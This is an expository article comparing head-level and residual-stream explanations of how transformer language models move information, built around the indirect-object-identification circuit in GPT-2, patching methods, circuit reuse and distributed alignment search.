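# Are Some Attention Heads Dedicated to Moving Information? Head-Level and Residual-Stream Accounts of Language Models Compared

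## How a transformer moves a name from one place to another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose characteristic part is the attention head, a small unit that carries information from one place in the text to another. A small model has over a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Since about 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs, have named particular heads after a job. A "name mover" head, for example, copies a person's name from earlier in the text to the place where that name should come next. Researchers disagree about how literally to take such labels. A head may do different things on different kinds of text, and all heads add their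 outputs to a shared running vector, in which their separate contributions are hard to tell apart.

### One prompt and its residual stream

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Grammar allows either name and general knowledge favours neither, so the answer has to come from the prompt. To find it, it is enough to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and give the other.

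The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The prompt has 14 positions, one for each word and one for the comma. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" is at position 14. The model predicts the next token at position 14, so information about "Mary" has to move there from position 2.

At each position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the embedding: a learned vector for the token plus, in GPT-2, another for its position. It then goes through a stack of layers. Every layer has a row of attention heads, which take in vectors from the current and earlier positions, and an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each position with no access to the others. Heads and MLPs never overwrite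 the vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At position i, after layer L, it is a plain sum:

xᵢ = embedding at i + outputs at i of all heads in layers 1 to L + outputs at i of all MLPs in layers 1 to L

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final vector at position 14 is the sum of 157 vectors (one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs), ignoring some constant terms.

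To get a prediction, the model rescales this final vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and then adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the logits as a sum of contributions, one from each head, each MLP and the embedding. The rescaling factor depends on the whole vector, which complicates this a little, so analysts usually treat the factor as fixed.

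A head's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so an account in terms of heads and an account in terms of the residual stream describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Adding up all the terms gives the residual stream, but the stream alone is not enough to recover each head's contribution, since many different combinations of head outputs could add up to the same vector.

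Unlike deposits in a bank account, the terms added to the residual stream depend on earlier ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, describes what happens when someone adds a vector v to the stream at a middle layer. The final vector does not simply shift by v, because every later head and MLP computes a non-linear function of its altered input. The final vector is still the sum of all the terms, but deleting a term worth two units can change that sum by more or less than two.

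### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets where the head attends. It compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position so far and gives every pair a score, which a softmax turns into attention weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere: it is a matrix that transforms the vector at the source position. In symbols, the head's output at position i is

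hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W_OV xⱼ, summed over all positions j up to and including i

and the attention weights are

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d )

where d is the head's internal width. That width is small, often 64 or 128 numbers, so a head picks up only a thin slice of the vectors it reads and writes into a thin slice of the vector it adds to.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. Once the attention weights are fixed, the effect of a source position depends only on the OV circuit and the vector at that position. For example, if positions 13 and 14 both attend to "Mary" with weight 0.6, the head writes the same "Mary" contribution at both.

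Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head H in one of the later layers is reading from position 14. It puts weight 0.6 on "Mary", 0.1 on each of the two "John" tokens and 0.2 on all other tokens combined. Suppose also that its OV circuit turns the vector of a name into one that raises that name's logit by 5 at full attention. H then adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" (0.6 × 5) and 1 to the logit of "John" (0.2 × 5). Information about "Mary" moves twelve positions in one step, without passing through the tokens in between.

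The OV circuit of H would have copied "John" equally well. H favours "Mary" because of its attention pattern, which requires the vector at position 14 to already contain some information that "John" appeared twice. Wang and colleagues attribute this information to earlier heads in a circuit (a subset of components that carries out a task) of 26 heads.

### Removing and replacing activations

To measure how much a head contributes to the answer, researchers need a score for the answer. Most of this literature uses the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its mean probability was only 49% because the model also assigns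 probability to other continuations.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for using the logit difference. First, contributions to the residual stream add up in the logit difference, whereas a head that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Second, a head that raises both names' logits equally, for example because it signals that a name comes next, leaves the difference unchanged. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure for the second reason. However, an intervention that only lowers the wrong answer's logit also improves the logit difference, so it is worth checking each logit separately.

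Suppose the logit difference on the Mary and John prompt is 4, and H contributes 2 of that. These numbers, and all later ones about H, are invented.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the output of H to zero. The logit difference would fall from 4 to 2 if later parts of the model did not respond to the change, but they usually do. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later parts may rely on the average output of H as if it were a constant, so the measured value might be 1.4. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the output of H with its average over a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average preserves the fact that the head writes some name, which is constant across the sentences, but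 loses which name it is.

Both kinds of ablation have a problem that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes. When a network spreads information over many units, disabling one unit disrupts everything it took part in, so it is hard to attribute the damage to a particular function.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

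1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt. In their IOI experiments the second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the original.

In the invented example, the altered prompt gives a logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") of −4. H now attends mostly to "John" and contributes −2 to that total. Patching H, by replacing its output with the one from the original prompt, changes its contribution from −2 to +2 and brings the total to 0. Zhang and Nanda rescale such results so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The patch scores 0.5 on that scale.

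The experimenter can apply the same operation to the residual stream by overwriting the entire vector at position 14, just after the layer that contains H, instead of one head's output.

| Intervention at position 14 | Prompt | Logit difference (invented) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4 | |
| Zero ablation of H | Original | 1.4 | |
| Mean ablation of H | Original | 2 | |
| None | Altered | −4 | 0 |
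| Patch the output of H | Altered | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch the whole residual vector | Altered | 3 | 0.88 |

The last patch recovers more because it brings over H's term together with every other term the model has added at that position so far. Patching there after the final layer would give a recovery of exactly 1 whatever the model's mechanism, since the prediction depends only on that vector. Patching the embedding at position 10 also gives full recovery, because it turns the altered prompt back into the original. Neither result locates a mechanism, but the layers between these extremes are informative. As the experimenter patches later layers, the effect shifts from position 10 to position 14, which shows roughly where information moves from one position to the other.

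Patching at position 2, the position of "Mary", would have no effect at any layer. The two prompts are identical up to position 9, and in this kind of transformer each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the stored vector is the same as the one it replaces. This pair of prompts can be used to trace how the model comes to predict one of the two names rather than the other. Tracing the name itself requires another pair, for instance one with "Alice" in place of "Mary", and the logit difference between those two names. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such changes to the IOI prompt, each of which reveals a different property.

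The direction of the patch also matters. Putting original activations into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Putting altered activations into the original run ("noising") tests whether the originals were necessary. If either of two heads can deliver "Mary" strongly enough on its own, noising just one leaves the answer intact, so both seem unnecessary, while denoising just one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising just one breaks it, and denoising just one doesn't restore it. These procedures remain standard. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, offers noising, denoising and zero ablation, with a warning that zero ablation pushes a model outside its normal range.

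Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream. Path patching confines it to chosen routes. Let E be an earlier head that writes, at position 14, a signal about which name is the repeated one. In the original run, replacing its output with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 (again invented). To find out how much of this passes through H, the experimenter follows the procedure of Wang and colleagues:

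1. Store the activations from both prompts.
2. Run the original prompt with the replaced output of E, holding every other head at its stored original value, so that the change can reach H only directly or through MLPs.
3. Record the query that H would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that query.

If the logit difference is 2, but 3.9 when the chosen route runs directly from E to the logits, then E works mainly by changing where H attends.

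The heads a study finds can depend on its method. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time with the altered prompt above, scored them by logit difference, and flagged those two standard deviations from the mean. They found only one of the three name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had identified with path patching and further checks.

### What "dedicated" means

Calling a head dedicated to moving names implies that it does only that job, that few other heads do it, and that it does it on every prompt where a name needs to be moved. Any one of these claims could be true of a head while the other two are false.

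The claim that a head has only one job covers all the text a model processes, including text with no names in it. A head that moved names and also matched brackets would be polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated jobs. IOI experiments cannot exclude this, because patching results hold only for the kind of prompts tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Wang and colleagues went beyond the IOI sentences in one check. They passed the vectors of many names through a head's OV matrix and counted how often the same name came out among the five highest logits. This measures how reliably the head copies a name if it attends to it, but not what else the head copies.

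The *small set* claim concerns the other heads. The label would be informative if three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small did nearly all the name moving, but misleading if forty each contributed a little. Ablating the set and checking whether the behaviour disappears is an imperfect test, because Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over when the name movers are removed. The size of the set therefore depends on whether one counts heads that contribute little in the intact model.

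The IOI sentences all come from 15 templates and their reorderings, so results on them may not hold for *every prompt*. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle of a prompt leaves the right answer unchanged, but both names then occur twice, so eliminating the repeated name no longer works. The model may still answer correctly, but the average over the standard sentences does not show whether it uses the same heads.

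None of this determines whether a head's function can transfer between inputs. The patching experiments above use pairs of nearly identical prompts. For cross-prompt transfer, an activation from one prompt must impose its content ("Mary"), or the operation it calls for (copy the name that occurs once), on a quite different prompt, and must do so more effectively than a matched control, such as the output of another head. A head could be dedicated in all three senses and still fail this test. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in the IOI circuit write mostly information about a name's position, and only partly about which name it is. When they replaced the outputs of four such heads with outputs from sentences in which the first mentions of the two names were swapped, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the model favoured the wrong name on average. The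 transferred outputs still signalled a position, but it was correct only for the sentences they came from.

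## The case for heads as dedicated mechanisms

Only attention heads move information between positions, so we can reasonably expect training to give some of them a fixed function. If it does, a small number of heads should account for performance on a task like IOI, and the same heads should appear in other tasks that require the same operation. This argument usually starts from the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small in 2022.

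### The IOI circuit step by step

The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven classes. Each head belongs to it at only one position, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero. On the Mary and John prompt, the classes work as follows.

| Class and heads | Acts at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" (5) | first "John" (4) | that "John" came just before |
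| Duplicate token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" (10) | first "John" (4) | that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" (10) | "went" (5) | the same signal |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" (14) | second "John" (10) | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" (14) | "Mary" (2) | "Mary" |
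| Negative name mover: 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" (14) | "Mary" (2) | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover: eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" (14) | varies | names, mainly after someone removes the name movers |

Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B that followed the first and raises the probability of another B. It can find that B because a previous token head has already written, at B's position, that the token before it was A. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went" in the same way, but the word "went" is not useful there. The useful part of their output is the location of the first "John", which the duplicate token heads also supply.

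The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, the repeated name) carry this signal from position 10 to position 14. There it becomes part of the vector that the name movers use to compute their queries. The signal suppresses their attention to both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path-patching the direct route from every head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference, and patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). Their copy scores, which measure how reliably a head's OV matrix reproduces a name, were all above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The copy score is the best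 evidence of the three for a fixed function, because it comes from the head's weights and does not depend on where the head attends in an IOI sentence.

Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. They speculate that such heads hedge the model's prediction, since confident wrong answers incur a high loss in training.

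The team path-patched the route from each earlier head into the name movers' queries to find out what directs their attention. The four S-inhibition heads stood out, and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51) on the second "John", and their output mostly signals a name's position.

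Six of the earlier heads also matched their labels in a test that involved no names. On sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. So these labels also describe the heads' behavior outside the 15 templates. The labels fit 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 less closely, and Wang and colleagues call these heads "fuzzy" because they also attend to other tokens.

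The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of those later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore depends on something in the later MLPs that the study did not identify.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

Evidence about individual heads does not show that the 26 heads together are the mechanism. Wang and colleagues test that claim using three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

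A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads, either of which can produce the answer. One group alone would be faithful, although the model uses both. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still match. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then for every set K of heads in C the gap

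|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are about 67 million such sets, so the team sampled them. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole class at a time. A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mix several classes (one consists of 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2) and suggest no obvious missing part. The circuit fails this test, which means that heads outside the 26 can matter a great deal once certain heads inside are gone.

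Minimality requires that removing any head in the circuit changes the result, at least after some others have been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, and removing the weakest heads produced a change of only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test also counts changes in either direction. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the name mover 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so in that setting 9.6 slightly hindered the answer.

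For comparison, the team tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the fuzzy ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so judged on faithfulness alone it would have been the better explanation. But it did much worse on completeness when tested with random sets and whole classes of heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

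The circuit did support one successful prediction, that repeating the right name as well as the wrong one would cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

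### How far the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure holds for one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same but varied the procedure, and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A score above 100% means that it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does.

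Several choices that look like technicalities changed the result:

- *Heads or connections.* The original test ablates whole heads. Ablating only the connections between components that are not part of the circuit gave substantially higher scores.
- *Replacement values.* Activations from a single sentence with three unrelated names gave lower scores than an average over many such sentences, and the score rose with the number of sentences in the average.
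- *Positions.* Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.
- *Order of averaging.* Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores.

The last choice can change the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average of 3 by the full model's average of 3.5 gives a score of 86%. Averaging the separate percentages for each prompt, 67% and 200%, gives 133%.

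The circuit's 26 heads reproduce the model's behaviour on average, but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

Part of the problem is that an ablation helps to define the task. Under mean ablation the circuit only has to choose the name, while under zero ablation it must also supply the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program instead of training it. One of its connections carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when activations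 are replaced with those from another input.

None of this affects the copy scores or the attention patterns, because measuring them involves no ablation. The claim that head 9.9 copies names is therefore unaffected, but a claim that these 26 heads are *the* IOI mechanism has to specify the ablation used.

### The same heads in another task

A dedicated head should be useful wherever the model needs its operation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such reuse in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They first repeated the IOI analysis and found the same main classes of heads. One head, the negative mover 19.1, behaved differently from its counterparts in GPT-2 small. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name instead of the correct name, and it helps the model answer correctly by lowering the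 repeated name's logit.

Their second task was Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example with other objects, then lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The task shares little grammar or vocabulary with IOI, but both require the model to copy one item out of several candidates.

Path patching revealed a similar sequence of steps. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. "Content gatherer" heads then bring information about the pencil to the final position, and mover heads use that information to attend to "blue" and copy it. The most important 2% of heads at each step totaled 32 across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only for IOI, and three content gatherers matter only for Colored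 Objects.

Two other tasks suggest that tasks do not always share so many components. Completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year depends mostly on MLPs, and only 3 of the 18 components involved are also in the IOI circuit. Naming a country's capital involves 16 components, 4 of which are also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. All four are mover heads, which here bring the capital from the country's position to the end of the prompt.

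Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to repair the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 medium always answers a Colored Objects prompt with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts but attend to right and wrong colours alike, and the negative mover mostly attends to the first token. When the researchers made these four heads attend equally to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

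Choosing where to direct the inhibition heads required knowing the right answer, so the higher accuracy is not surprising in itself. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. Changing the inhibition heads made the mover heads, which were not themselves altered, pay less attention to the wrong colours, and roughly tripled their average contribution to the right answer. This effect is expected from the IOI circuit, but here it appeared in prompts with no indirect object.

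A head that copies "Mary" in one prompt and "blue" in another is not a *name* mover, but it can still be dedicated if its job is to copy whichever item the earlier heads have singled out. This broader description predicts less, however, and Merullo and colleagues note that many heads in the last third of GPT-2 medium contribute to copying. The description would not predict the behavior of one of them, 19.15, which attends too strongly to the word "brown", even when it appears only in the solved example, and causes a large share of the errors.

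The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the ten IOI heads in XL kept their type on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but they were not among the top ten for that task. A larger model seems to have more heads of each type.

### The same role at different points in training

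Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether circuits last as training continues. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at 154 points in training. They traced circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training text. At every model size, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. One would expect this order if the ability depends on those heads.

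Individual heads did not always keep the role. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to solve the task.

To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step went through the expected classes of heads. At the last step, the name movers and the "copy suppression" heads, which in Pythia lower the logit of the wrong name, together accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the logits. For the earlier steps, from repetition detectors to S-inhibition heads and from those to the name movers, the share was generally above 50%. The shares stayed fairly stable when individual heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models. Models of different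 sizes differed slightly; for instance, the 160-million-parameter model does not use duplicate token heads, while others do.

These results come from one family of models, and the tasks are simple enough for small models to learn. Within those limits, they support dedicated roles more than permanently dedicated heads. Head 4.6 was a name mover at 10 billion tokens but no longer at 40 billion, with little outward sign of the change.

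### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

All names in the IOI sentences are one token long, so those experiments cannot show whether a head copies a token or its meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two kinds of copying in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which are all larger than the GPT-2 models.

Their test relies on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". It has four steps:

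1. Build a prompt from a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random string again and a "w".
2. Build a second prompt with different random tokens in the first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the last "w", and put it into the second prompt at the same position.
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises one position later.

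The next token at the patched position is "w", so a head that promotes "ax" carries information about more than the next token. A head's concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 words and names. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens in place of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

The two scores did not correlate, and the highest-ranked heads overlapped little. The two groups also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token copiers attend to its first token and concept copiers to its last, where models tend to collect information about the whole word. When the team measured how strongly heads promoted the second of several *random* tokens, the largest effect was at least three times smaller, which suggests that concept copiers do not simply carry several tokens at once.

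Ablation separated the groups more sharply. The team gave Llama-2-7b a list of ten words and had it produce a second list with the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. Without the top concept copiers, the model got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the top token copiers, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either group can copy them. The opposite effects of the two ablations are much harder to attribute to general disruption, the objection that Millière and Buckner raise, than the effect of a single ablation would be.

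When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token copiers in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b, after the same ablation, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. They also moved the outputs of the top 80 concept copiers from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, so these heads appear to carry meaning that does not depend on language.

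The division has exceptions. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranks third among the token copiers but also attends to the ends of words, and the team suggests that some heads copy the next "thing", whether token or word. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the effects of removing token copiers were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The groups are also not especially small. The translation experiment involved about 8% of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads, compared with three name movers among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

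### A model trained only on IOI

A head in a language model processes all kinds of text. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, removed that complication by training tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, an answer marker, and the other name as the answer. With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or layer normalisation.

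One layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. One layer with two heads, and the same number of parameters, solved every sequence. Let m and j be the directions in the residual stream that stand for "Mary" and "John", and let "Mary" be the right answer. The first head writes roughly a(m + j), for some strength a, and the second roughly b(m − j). Their sum is

a(m + j) + b(m − j) = (a + b)m + (a − b)j

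If a and b are about equal, "John" cancels out and "Mary" remains. The match is only approximate, because the second head also writes somewhat in the m + j direction.

This is a clear case of heads specialising when a task favours it, but the specialisation depends on the model's design. Without positional information, a two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy, and its heads had similar attention patterns. In a model with two layers of one head each, the second head relied on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. The two-head model's perfect score with positional information is also weak evidence of generalisation, because training covered every possible sequence.

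Adhikari suggests that circuits in models like GPT-2 are more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once. The experiment fits this explanation but does not test it, because no model in the study learned a second task. Even in this simple setting, a head's importance depends on how it is measured. The first head raises both names' logits equally, so it contributes nothing to the logit difference, but when a and b are equal it supplies half of the correct name's final logit.

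## The case for the residual stream as the unit of explanation

When head 4.6 of the small Pythia model lost its name-moving role during training, any explanation that cited it became outdated, but an explanation of what information reaches the final position still held. Researchers who favour the residual stream as the unit of explanation therefore specify a variable, such as which of two names occurs once. They then say at which token position, after which layer and in which subspace (a set of directions in the residual-stream vector, often just one) the model represents it. They consider which heads wrote the variable there much less important.

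### Later components read only the sum

A name mover computes its query from the whole vector at the final position. Suppose, for illustration, that three S-inhibition heads add 2, 1 and 1 along the direction that query responds to. If a single head added 4 instead, and the rest of the vector stayed the same, the name mover would attend to the same tokens with exactly the same weights. Every later head and MLP would also be unaffected, because each receives only the sum.

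A representation in the residual stream is also easier to test than a circuit. An experimenter can overwrite all or part of a vector and check whether the prediction changes as expected, without first listing the heads that contribute. Such lists are hard to complete, as the IOI circuit's failed completeness test shows. The residual vector at a given position and layer includes every earlier contribution at that position, whether or not anyone has traced its source. However, later heads can still fetch information from other positions, so the vector is not the whole state of the model.

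### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, make a broader argument for starting from representations, using a contrast from cognitive neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" view explains cognition by connections between neurons in circuits, and they place most mechanistic interpretability there. The "Hopfieldian" view, which they adopt for neural networks, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argue that circuits take a lot of manual work to find, and that circuit explanations have succeeded with simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They add that some networks keep working after researchers remove layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

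Researchers show a model many texts that vary in some concept, such as honesty, record its activations, and fit a linear model to find a direction in them that tracks the concept. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls this step representation reading and distinguishes it from representation control, which changes the activations to steer the output. Zou and colleagues report that their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

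The argument from removed layers is weaker than it looks, because a circuit with backup heads, like the one for IOI, can also survive the loss of some of its parts. Honesty is also a broad property of a text, whereas moving "Mary" from position 2 to position 14 involves a particular item and particular positions. This work therefore supports the general approach but provides little evidence about how models move names.

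Finding a direction that tracks a concept also doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the word plays no role in anything the pond does. To show that a model uses a variable, researchers have to change it and observe the effect.

### Learning which subspace holds a variable

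Overwriting an entire residual vector changes everything it contains. To change only one variable, the experimenter has to know which part of the vector holds it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding that part, distributed alignment search (DAS).

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

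h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Only p = q = 1 achieves this, with hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28.

To test whether h₁ stores p, we take p = 0, q = 1 as the base input, which gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and replace h₁ with its value from the run with p = q = 1, which is 0.60. If h₁ stored p, this would make p true and change the output to "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false".

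The network represents p across both hidden units. Its hidden vector is the input (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour, and pick one of its variables.
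2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions for the variable.
3. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and rotate both vectors.
4. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the model finish its run.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm would give if only that variable had changed. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the model's weights alone.
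6. Test the learned rotation on new pairs of prompts.

For a variable that takes up a single direction v of length 1, steps 3 and 4 amount to

new vector = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. The number of dimensions is a separate choice. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes trying several sizes and keeping the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns the size along with the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives each variable its own subspace and adds another for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

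Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The accuracy of swapping those two intermediate results reached 100% with DAS, compared with at most 60% in a search over groups of individual neurons and at most 73% using the neurons closest to the subspaces DAS learned.

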